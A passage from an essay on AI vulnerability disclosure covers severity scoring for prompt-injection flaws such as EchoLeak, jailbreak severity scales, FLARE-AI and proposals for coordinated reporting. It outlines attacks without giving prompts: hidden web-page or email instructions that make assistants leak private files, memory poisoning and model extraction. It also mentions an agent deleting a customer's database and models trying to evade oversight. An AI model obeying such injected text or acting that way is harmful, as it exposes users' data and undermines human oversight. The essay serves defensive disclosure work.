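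The user interaction value is harder to set for an AI assistant. Ravia calls EchoLeak a "zero-click" flaw because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click a link. But the victim does have to ask Copilot a question, and the answer has to draw on the attacker's email. Microsoft counted this as no interaction. If it had counted the question as interaction, the score would have been 8.2 (high) instead of 9.3 (critical).

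CVSS also doesn't include an attack's success rate. Its closest metric is attack complexity, which is either low or high. Changing it to high would cut the US database's score for EchoLeak from 7.5 to 5.9, whether the attack worked nine times in ten or once in a hundred. An unreliable attack can still be dangerous if it is easy to repeat. If each malicious email has an independent 10% chance of working, an attacker who sends 22 of them has about a 90% chance of at least one success. The success rate can also change whenever the vendor updates the model, so a score may soon be out of date.

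CVSS is even less suited to jailbreaks. If a chatbot's dangerous answer harms no one's data, the confidentiality, integrity and availability impacts are all zero, and the flaw scores 0. An assessor could argue that bypassing a safeguard is a minor loss of integrity, which would give 5.3 for a chatbot that needs no login. Either way, the score would be the same whether the chatbot told a rude joke or explained how to make a nerve agent.

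### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft has its own severity table for AI flaws. In the version from November 2024, the rating depends mostly on what the attacker achieves.

| Flaw | What the attacker achieves | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or adversarial example | Steals another user's data or acts for that user, without any interaction | Critical |
| | The same, with a click or other interaction | Important |
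| | Only changes the model's output | Content issue, assessed separately |
| Data or model poisoning | Affects other users | Critical |
| | Affects only the attacker | Low |
| Model extraction | Copies a confidential model | Critical |
| | Copies a public model | Low |
| Extraction of the system prompt | Reads the developer's standing instructions | Not in scope |

Microsoft's severity table gives prompt injection and adversarial examples identical ratings, so a report filed under the wrong one of these names would get the same severity. The table also covers the kind of model extraction research that began with Tramèr and colleagues in 2016. Its example of extraction is a "functionally equivalent copy" made only from the model's answers, whereas Google's 2023 rules required extracting the exact architecture or weights.

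For flaws that extract information indirectly, Microsoft also requires the attacker to be sufficiently confident in the result. An attacker who can guess only slightly better than chance whether a patient's record was in the training data may not meet this requirement. Microsoft doesn't give a numerical threshold, which leaves its staff some discretion.

Most jailbreaks count as content issues. Microsoft said in 2023 that a manipulated answer shown only to the attacker was out of scope, and asked researchers to send such findings through the product's feedback channel.

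Researchers can't always work out a flaw's rating from Microsoft's published table. Microsoft labelled the June 2026 Copilot flaw "critical", but according to its CVSS assessment, the attack requires user interaction. That would make the flaw "important" under the 2024 table. Its CVSS score was 6.5, which is "medium" on the standard scale. Microsoft may have revised the table since 2024 or weighed something that the public page doesn't mention.

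### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Anthropic is developing it with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes it as explicitly modelled on CVSS, but CJS rates what a jailbreak lets an attacker do to others rather than the effect on the vulnerable product, which is what CVSS rates.

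Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Raters add up the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and assign CJS-0. They may raise the final level if the calculation seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

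Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could, it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because any ordinary scanner finds the flaw. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but a jailbreak's severity can fall without the developer fixing anything. For example, the capability gain may disappear as soon as a rival releases a model that does the same work without a jailbreak.

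The scale handles unreliable results better than CVSS does. If a jailbroken model produces twenty supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can tell which two are real, the capability gain is lower, because the attacker still needs an expert. But one sufficiently dangerous result can raise the level even if the technique rarely works.

Assessors can also raise the severity level when a jailbreak has no near-term fix. Bug bounties often do the opposite and give less weight to flaws that are hard to fix. OpenAI's older rules excluded model safety issues partly for that reason. The lack of a fix may be a good reason not to pay a reward, but it doesn't make a flaw less severe.

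The discoverability axis gives zero to a jailbreak that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and the full score to one that is already public. This is a sensible guide to how urgently the developer should act, but it would be a bad basis for rewards, since the researcher who did the most difficult work and kept quiet about it would earn the least.

A shared scale leaves open the question of who should apply it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished rubrics, and have an incentive to grade them low. The rule against lowering a CJS level offers limited protection, because a developer can still give low scores on the four axes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the draft, but want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. They also want similar scales for other dangers.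 A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon, for example, currently has no CJS score.

### The case for standard categories, and against

Ravia argues that AI security needs finer categories, and compares EchoLeak to the buffer overflow, a much older kind of bug. "Buffer overflow" covers a large family of memory errors, and programmers needed the narrower term "stack overflow" before they could develop a specific defence called a stack canary. Ravia's team proposes the term "LLM Scope Violation" for cases such as EchoLeak, in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent.

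Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post that borrows the title of Ravia's report, was less impressed by EchoLeak's novelty and called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He calls the conditions that make these attacks possible the "lethal trifecta" of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out. He is probably right that the attack wasn't fundamentally new, but a narrower name could still help developers look for the flaw. It could also help Aim Labs, which sells a product to guard against scope violations.

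Standard categories more clearly help people who compare reports. If two companies file a flaw as CWE-1427, a researcher can find both reports without guessing what each company calls it. Microsoft similarly uses an ATLAS number when it warns customers about "memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants false instructions in an AI assistant's saved memory.

Shared names and severity scales do much less to settle what a vendor will accept, because each vendor decides its own scope. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, for example, include OWASP categories on their forms, but Piao and colleagues found 49 vendors on such platforms whose policies don't mention AI. Researchers can't tell from the categories whether those vendors accept reports of AI flaws.

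Categories also change quickly. In 2023, Microsoft chose "command injection" over "prompt injection", partly because the instructions might arrive in an image instead of text. By November 2024, its severity table used "prompt injection", but the EchoLeak entry of June 2025 went back to "AI command injection". OWASP's numbers have changed meaning too. LLM04 meant denial of service in the 2023 list but means data and model poisoning in the 2025 list, so a report that gives only the number is ambiguous. Model theft no longer has its own entry in the 2025 list and now comes under "unbounded consumption".

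Some categories are rarely used. By July 2026, more than eight years after MITRE created its category for adversarial examples, GCVE listed only six CVE entries under it. Researchers have published far more attacks, but most target models rather than products with a vendor who could file an entry. MITRE also tells people to review each case carefully before using the category, which it considers too broad.

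A rule based on outcomes avoids much of this trouble. If a vendor accepts any report of one customer reading another's data, its policy covers EchoLeak, whatever people call the attack, as well as techniques nobody has invented yet. A vendor with a closed list, such as Atlassian, has to revise it each time researchers find a new technique.

Vendors would therefore do better to define their scope by outcome and use standard names only as examples. But an outcome rule covers only the outcomes the vendor thought to include. Most existing policies address harm to the vendor and its customers. To cover the worst jailbreaks, they would also have to include cases where the model gives serious help with harming people who have never used the product.

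## Shared reporting channels between researchers and companies

Naming a flaw precisely does little good if only one of the affected companies hears about it. Since 2024, researchers have made four main proposals for getting reports to everyone who needs them. They differ on who should judge a report, who should see it and whether reporters must identify themselves.

### Panels, standard reports and safe harbour

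The earliest proposal is coordinated flaw disclosure, from Cattell and colleagues in 2024. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's intent and scope, so the developer would have to record both in an extended model card, a document that sets out what the model is for, what it isn't for and its known limits. A researcher would report behaviour that departs from the card, an automated process would try to reproduce it, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

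Developers would have an incentive to write narrow cards. A company that described its chatbot only as a writing aid could dismiss reports of dangerous medical advice. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose expanding the scope to include common uses that the developer didn't foresee. That answers the objection fairly well, as long as the company accepts someone else's view of which uses are common.

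Hundreds of people tried the procedure at DEF CON, a hacker conference. According to *FLARE-AI*, participants received detailed model cards and filed reports with statistical evidence, and an independent panel mediated disputes. The pilot shows that the procedure can work at an organised event, but a company has much more to lose when a panel rules against a product it sells.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a broader plan by 34 authors from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd. The plan starts with a standard report in which the researcher identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. For bad outputs, the researcher should also say how often they occur. One dangerous answer shows only that the failure can happen, whereas 12 in 200 attempts suggest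 a rate of 6%, with a plausible range of 3% to 10%.

Under the proposal, developers would open a reporting programme with a broad scope and accept anonymous reports. They would also offer a safe harbour, promising not to take legal action unless they had evidence that the researcher broke their testing rules. Many terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which could cover a lot of ordinary research. HackerOne published a safe harbour specifically for AI research in January 2026.

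A safe harbour protects researchers only from the companies that adopt it. Someone who wants to test the same attack on four companies' models needs a safe harbour from each, and may reasonably leave out a company that hasn't adopted one. That company is then the least likely to hear about the flaw.

The last part of the plan is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send each report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies that need it, and later to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the embargo and handle requests to extend it. Longpre and Appel point out that many products contain another developer's model without the public knowing, so a researcher can't compile the list of recipients alone.

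### FLARE-AI

Longpre and several of his co-authors released FLARE-AI, a website for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system, on 1 July 2026. They had first audited 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security organisations and collectors of AI incidents. The table shows seven of those systems, with FLARE-AI's form for comparison.

| Form | What it takes | Required fields | All fields |
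|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities in Google's systems | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any system | 6 | 13–19 |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 |
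| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| FLARE-AI | Any flaw or incident in any system | 6 | 17–30 |

The audit found five recurring problems:

- Channels are hard to find and often unclear about what happens next. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports.
- Scope is hard to interpret. Google's rules describe four categories of prompt attack and accept three of them.
- Forms leave out details that would speed up triage. Developers want to know the model version and whether the researcher used the website, the API or another company's product, but most forms ask only for the model's name.
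- Reports rarely travel from one organisation to another. Eight of the 12 systems have a process for sharing reports, but there is little evidence that AI developers share them with competitors.
- Few forms help people whose evidence may be illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children that a model has generated.

The fourth finding shows a weakness in audits of this kind. They count the security forms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as sharing processes, but they would also count a process that nobody uses.

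The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Those who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted detail. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires six fields and shows the others only when they are relevant. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site directs them to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material.

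The answers to the other two questions determine which further questions appear on the form. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's database without any attacker counts as an incident of harm, and a prompt injection that nobody has used yet counts as a vulnerability. Because the form accepts both, it would catch some of the failures that bug bounties miss. The reporter can then download the completed report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, or choose who should receive it.

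A standard form doesn't guarantee consistent answers. The sample report in *FLARE-AI* labels the 2024 theft of part of an OpenAI model as malicious use that caused real-world harm, even though Carlini and colleagues carried it out with OpenAI's approval. The security coordinators consulted for *FLARE-AI* had warned that the term "real-world" was ambiguous, and the sample suggests they were right.

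The sample also names only OpenAI as the affected developer, although Google changed its product because of the same attack. FLARE-AI chooses recipients based on the systems that the reporter selects. If she doesn't know that another company's model has the flaw, the site may not include that company as a recipient.

A human coordinator can help with this. FLARE-AI's connections include VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to manage disclosure cases. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts and the university's AI security team review each report that arrives this way. If they think a report warrants action, they contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also issue a CVE number and a public note.

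FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at launch. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download. The academic paper makes the system sound more complete because it describes automatic delivery to a choice of dozens of organisations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called the project early-stage in August, and its makers don't seem to have announced full delivery since.

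The connection to VINCE may also have become less useful. According to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA stopped taking reports through VINCE after 17 November 2026 and moved its cases to its own platform. CERT/CC still accepts reports through VINCE, but anyone who wants CISA to act has to use the new platform.

### An independent clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house that would accept jailbreaks all year and grade them against a standard scale, with help from outside specialists. It would notify all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a single embargo. It would also help developers share fixes, for instance by hosting data for training their filters.

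After the embargo, the clearing house would help the researcher publish, pay her from a fund the developers supply, and release statistics on how often each model fails and how long repairs take. These statistics might be its most valuable output, because outsiders have only scattered accounts of individual cases.

In the 2025 proposal, Longpre and Appel want developers to accept anonymous reports, but under this plan the clearing house would check the identity of everyone who submits one. Checks make sense for people who will receive money or confidential material, but less so for someone who only wants to report a jailbreak she already has. If the clearing house turns her away, the jailbreak remains just as dangerous and the developer isn't told about it. A clearing house could accept anonymous reports and check only the people who want something in return.

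Funding could also be a problem. If developers pay for the rewards, the clearing house will be grading its own funders' products, and a company that dislikes its grades could stop paying. Contributions that companies commit to several years in advance would reduce this pressure.

### One flaw in four companies' models

A hypothetical researcher, Maya, discovers that an instruction hidden in a web page makes OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants send a user's private files to a stranger. She reports the flaw to both companies that day. She later finds it in Google's assistant and tells Google on day 20, then finds it in SpaceXAI's and tells that company on day 40. Each company gets 90 days.

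Alternatively, she sends one report to a coordinator on the first day. The coordinator takes two weeks to check it, finds that all four assistants are affected and notifies the companies at the same time. The number of fields below comes from FLARE-AI's audit, and the dates are invented.

| | Four separate reports | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's work | Find four channels, read four policies and answer four companies' questions | File one report and answer the coordinator's questions |
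| Forms | Three forms with 17 or 18 required fields in total, plus an email to SpaceXAI | One form with 6 required fields, or 13 if she goes straight to CERT/CC |
| When the companies learn of the flaw | Days 0, 0, 20 and 40 | Day 14 |
| When the embargoes end | Days 90, 90, 110 and 130 | Day 104 |
| Who else learns before publication | Nobody, unless Maya or a company tells them | The coordinator, and any other companies or agencies it alerts |

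The main advantage of using a coordinator is that all the companies share one disclosure date. With separate reports, OpenAI could publicly describe its fix on day 90, when SpaceXAI has had the report for only 50 days, and attackers could then try the same trick on SpaceXAI's users. The disadvantage is that OpenAI and Anthropic hear about the flaw two weeks later than if Maya had told them directly.

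A shared channel would also give researchers fewer forms to fill in, though this is a smaller benefit. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. At that rate, four reports would take about three hours, which is annoying but short compared to the weeks many researchers spend on an attack.

Maya could also have tested all four assistants at the start and contacted the companies herself on the same day. The coordinator is therefore most useful when the researcher doesn't know who else is affected, or when a company ignores her. If the flaw were a biological jailbreak, her first choice of route would matter even more, because a non-disclosure agreement with one company could prevent her from telling the rest.

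CERT/CC first emails the reporter a tracking number. The report stays pending while coordinators decide whether to take the case, and they may ask the reporter questions before deciding, according to CERT/CC's *Submitting a case*. If they accept it, the reporter and the companies can discuss the flaw in one shared space. CERT/CC says this is faster and builds trust when a case involves several vendors.

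Some parts of its form fit AI products badly. For example, it asks which version the reporter tested. Users of a hosted chatbot may have to write "unknown", and the developer may then struggle to work out which model produced the result.

### Channels that already exist

CERT/CC has coordinated software disclosures since 1988 and has some experience with AI. In 2019, it published a note about a way to bypass Cylance's machine-learning malware detector, but Cattell and colleagues report that the flaw never got a CVE entry. CERT/CC also helped find more suppliers affected by Trojan Source, and finding everyone who shares a weakness is much the same task when the weakness is in an AI system.

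The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement could be quicker than any outside coordinator, but it does not help a researcher whose report never gets past the first company's triage staff. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum's members to publish how much they use the agreement.

Organisations that test AI models have started to set their own disclosure rules. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires independent evaluators to publish a disclosure policy and follow it. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has one such policy. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws, which include most of the problems Transluce finds in models' behaviour and safeguards. The policy gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities and leaves Transluce free to publish its research.

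Transluce's policy counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, which gives developers more consideration than most of them give jailbreak reports. But the policy also requires a security vulnerability to have a specific and feasible technical fix. Many universal jailbreaks have none, so the example doesn't quite fit the definition. It would be simpler to give advance notice whenever it is likely to reduce harm, which is the policy's stated aim.

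In August 2026, the Linux Foundation presented SAFE, a platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*. More channels may help, but if each one has its own form and rules, researchers will face the same problems that FLARE-AI's audit found.

### Too many reports

Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which organises public tests of AI systems, thinks FLARE-AI could be useful. But she says such schemes face serious challenges, including large numbers of minor reports and the need for backing from credible organisations (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*).

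Invalid vulnerability reports are already a problem for ordinary software projects. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their bug bounty in January 2026 after the share of valid reports fell from over 15% to under 5%.

Apple has limited how many reports each researcher can submit, and those who reach the limit must wait 30 days. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, citing the *Financial Times*, the limit stopped the startup Bynario from reporting a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Researchers can ask for a higher limit, and Apple has since contacted Bynario. The cap is still a crude filter because it blocks good and bad reports alike once a researcher reaches it.

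A site that sends each report to many companies could increase the number of reports they have to review, whereas a coordinator that checks reports first could reduce it. For example, if 20 reports each concern the same four companies' models and only one report is valid, a site that forwards everything leaves the companies with 80 reviews in total. If a coordinator reads the 20 reports and forwards only the valid one, the total falls to 24. The coordinator does 20 of those reviews, so somebody has to pay for its work, and it will sometimes reject a real flaw.

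Duplicate reports are another burden. Security researchers told FLARE-AI's designers that people might submit many slightly reworded versions of the same jailbreak, and suggested software that compares the meaning of reports instead of their exact text. Such software needs a collection of earlier reports to search, but FLARE-AI is designed not to keep one.

AI tools that find bugs in other companies' software have added to the pressure, because somebody has to check every finding. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, cites a count by the security company VulnCheck of more than 23,000 findings from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which had led to 126 published entries. The other findings aren't necessarily wrong, since maintainers may still be fixing some and others may be duplicates.

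The US government has set up a clearing house called Gold Eagle to help handle software flaws found by AI, Cybersecurity Dive reports. OpenAI has published a five-stage plan for handling the flaws its models find in software, in which the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. Neither scheme is a channel for reporting jailbreaks of OpenAI's own models, though both may need time from the same experts who handle reports of flaws in AI systems.

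### Dangerous secrets and reluctant companies

A coordinator that receives every serious jailbreak would hold a collection that criminals and spies would want to steal. FLARE-AI's makers acknowledge this danger, so the site doesn't store reports centrally. But the recipients still have copies. If each recipient had an independent 2% chance of leaking a report during the embargo, sending it to four would carry about an 8% risk of a leak, and sending it to twelve about 22%.

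A clearing house couldn't avoid the problem in the same way, because it would need records to grade jailbreaks and publish statistics. But it could delete the harmful answers once specialists had graded them and keep only the dates, the affected models and a general description, which would be enough for most statistics.

Secrecy also protects less if attackers already know about the flaw. Among the exploited software flaws in VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, about 23% were exploited on or before the day of disclosure. This is an argument for short embargoes, at least for flaws that are easy to find.

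Companies also have reason to be wary of a clearing house, because it would keep an independent record of when it notified them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies already fear lawsuits over jailbreak reports. The record might make developers act faster, but it might also discourage them from joining.

When a vendor doesn't cooperate, CERT/CC can publish the finding anyway, so no single vendor can suppress it indefinitely, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note. The threat of publication is much weaker for a biological jailbreak, because no responsible coordinator would publish the method while it still worked. A coordinator could still announce that a company had left a serious report unanswered for 90 days, which would embarrass the company without helping attackers. SpaceXAI might have answered Barton-Cooper's report if it had expected such an announcement.

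### What the law requires

Laws could require companies to take part, but existing ones mostly cover ordinary security flaws or incidents that have already happened. Cattell and colleagues list the older disclosure duties. US civilian agencies and many federal IT contractors must have vulnerability disclosure policies, and the Food and Drug Administration includes disclosure in its guidance for medical device makers. In the EU, the NIS 2 Directive requires critical infrastructure operators to have disclosure procedures.

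The EU's Cyber Resilience Act extends such duties to software makers. As adopted, it has required them since September 2026 to tell the authorities about actively exploited vulnerabilities, but it does not require them to have a disclosure policy until December 2027. An AI company could probably comply with all of these rules while refusing reports of jailbreaks, because the rules use the traditional idea of a vulnerability.

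The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, though its similar duty for high-risk systems doesn't apply yet. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. A jailbreak that a researcher has demonstrated but nobody has used may not count as an incident under either law.

Two US bills from June 2026 would add federal rules for reporting AI flaws. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) would have NIST set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database of flaws. A later text from the House Science Committee (2026) would allow NIST to adapt an existing database or have an outside organisation run it. FLARE-AI's makers, some of whom advised on the bill, told Knight that the bill would give developers an incentive to fix their systems. That may be true if buyers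 look at the database, but companies wouldn't have to respond to reports because the programme is voluntary.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require companies to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS, citing Reuters. These include attempts by models to evade human oversight. For the most serious threats, the department would have 48 hours to inform Congress. The government would learn more about what companies discover, but outside researchers would still need a way to report their own findings to the companies.

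### Do shared channels speed up fixes?

There is little evidence so far that any shared channel gets AI flaws fixed sooner. Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by filing reports about real flaws they had found. Their comments improved the form, but the tests didn't measure what happened to a report afterwards. The paper leaves reporting rates, triage speed and coordination to future research.

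*FLARE-AI* cites a 2010 study by Arora and colleagues as evidence that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up patching. This supports setting a firm publication date, but the study concerned ordinary software, which vendors can patch more easily than an AI model. By contrast, in the study of French maritime organisations, those that received reports fixed serious problems no faster than those that didn't.

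It helps to divide the time to fix into three parts:

time to fix = delivery + triage + repair

Delivery is the time until a report reaches someone who can act on it. A shared channel can shorten delivery, and perhaps triage if it includes a first check of the evidence, but it can do little to shorten repair unless companies also share their fixes. A better channel would have saved almost no time on Preamble's report of prompt injection, because all of the delay was in repair. Delivery or triage seems to have failed completely for Barton-Cooper's report to xAI, so a coordinator could have made a large difference.

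Researchers could test this with the clearing house's planned statistics if the clearing house recorded when each company received a report, accepted it and released a fix. They could compare companies that joined early with those that joined later. They would also have to agree whether a jailbreak counts as fixed when a reworded version still works.
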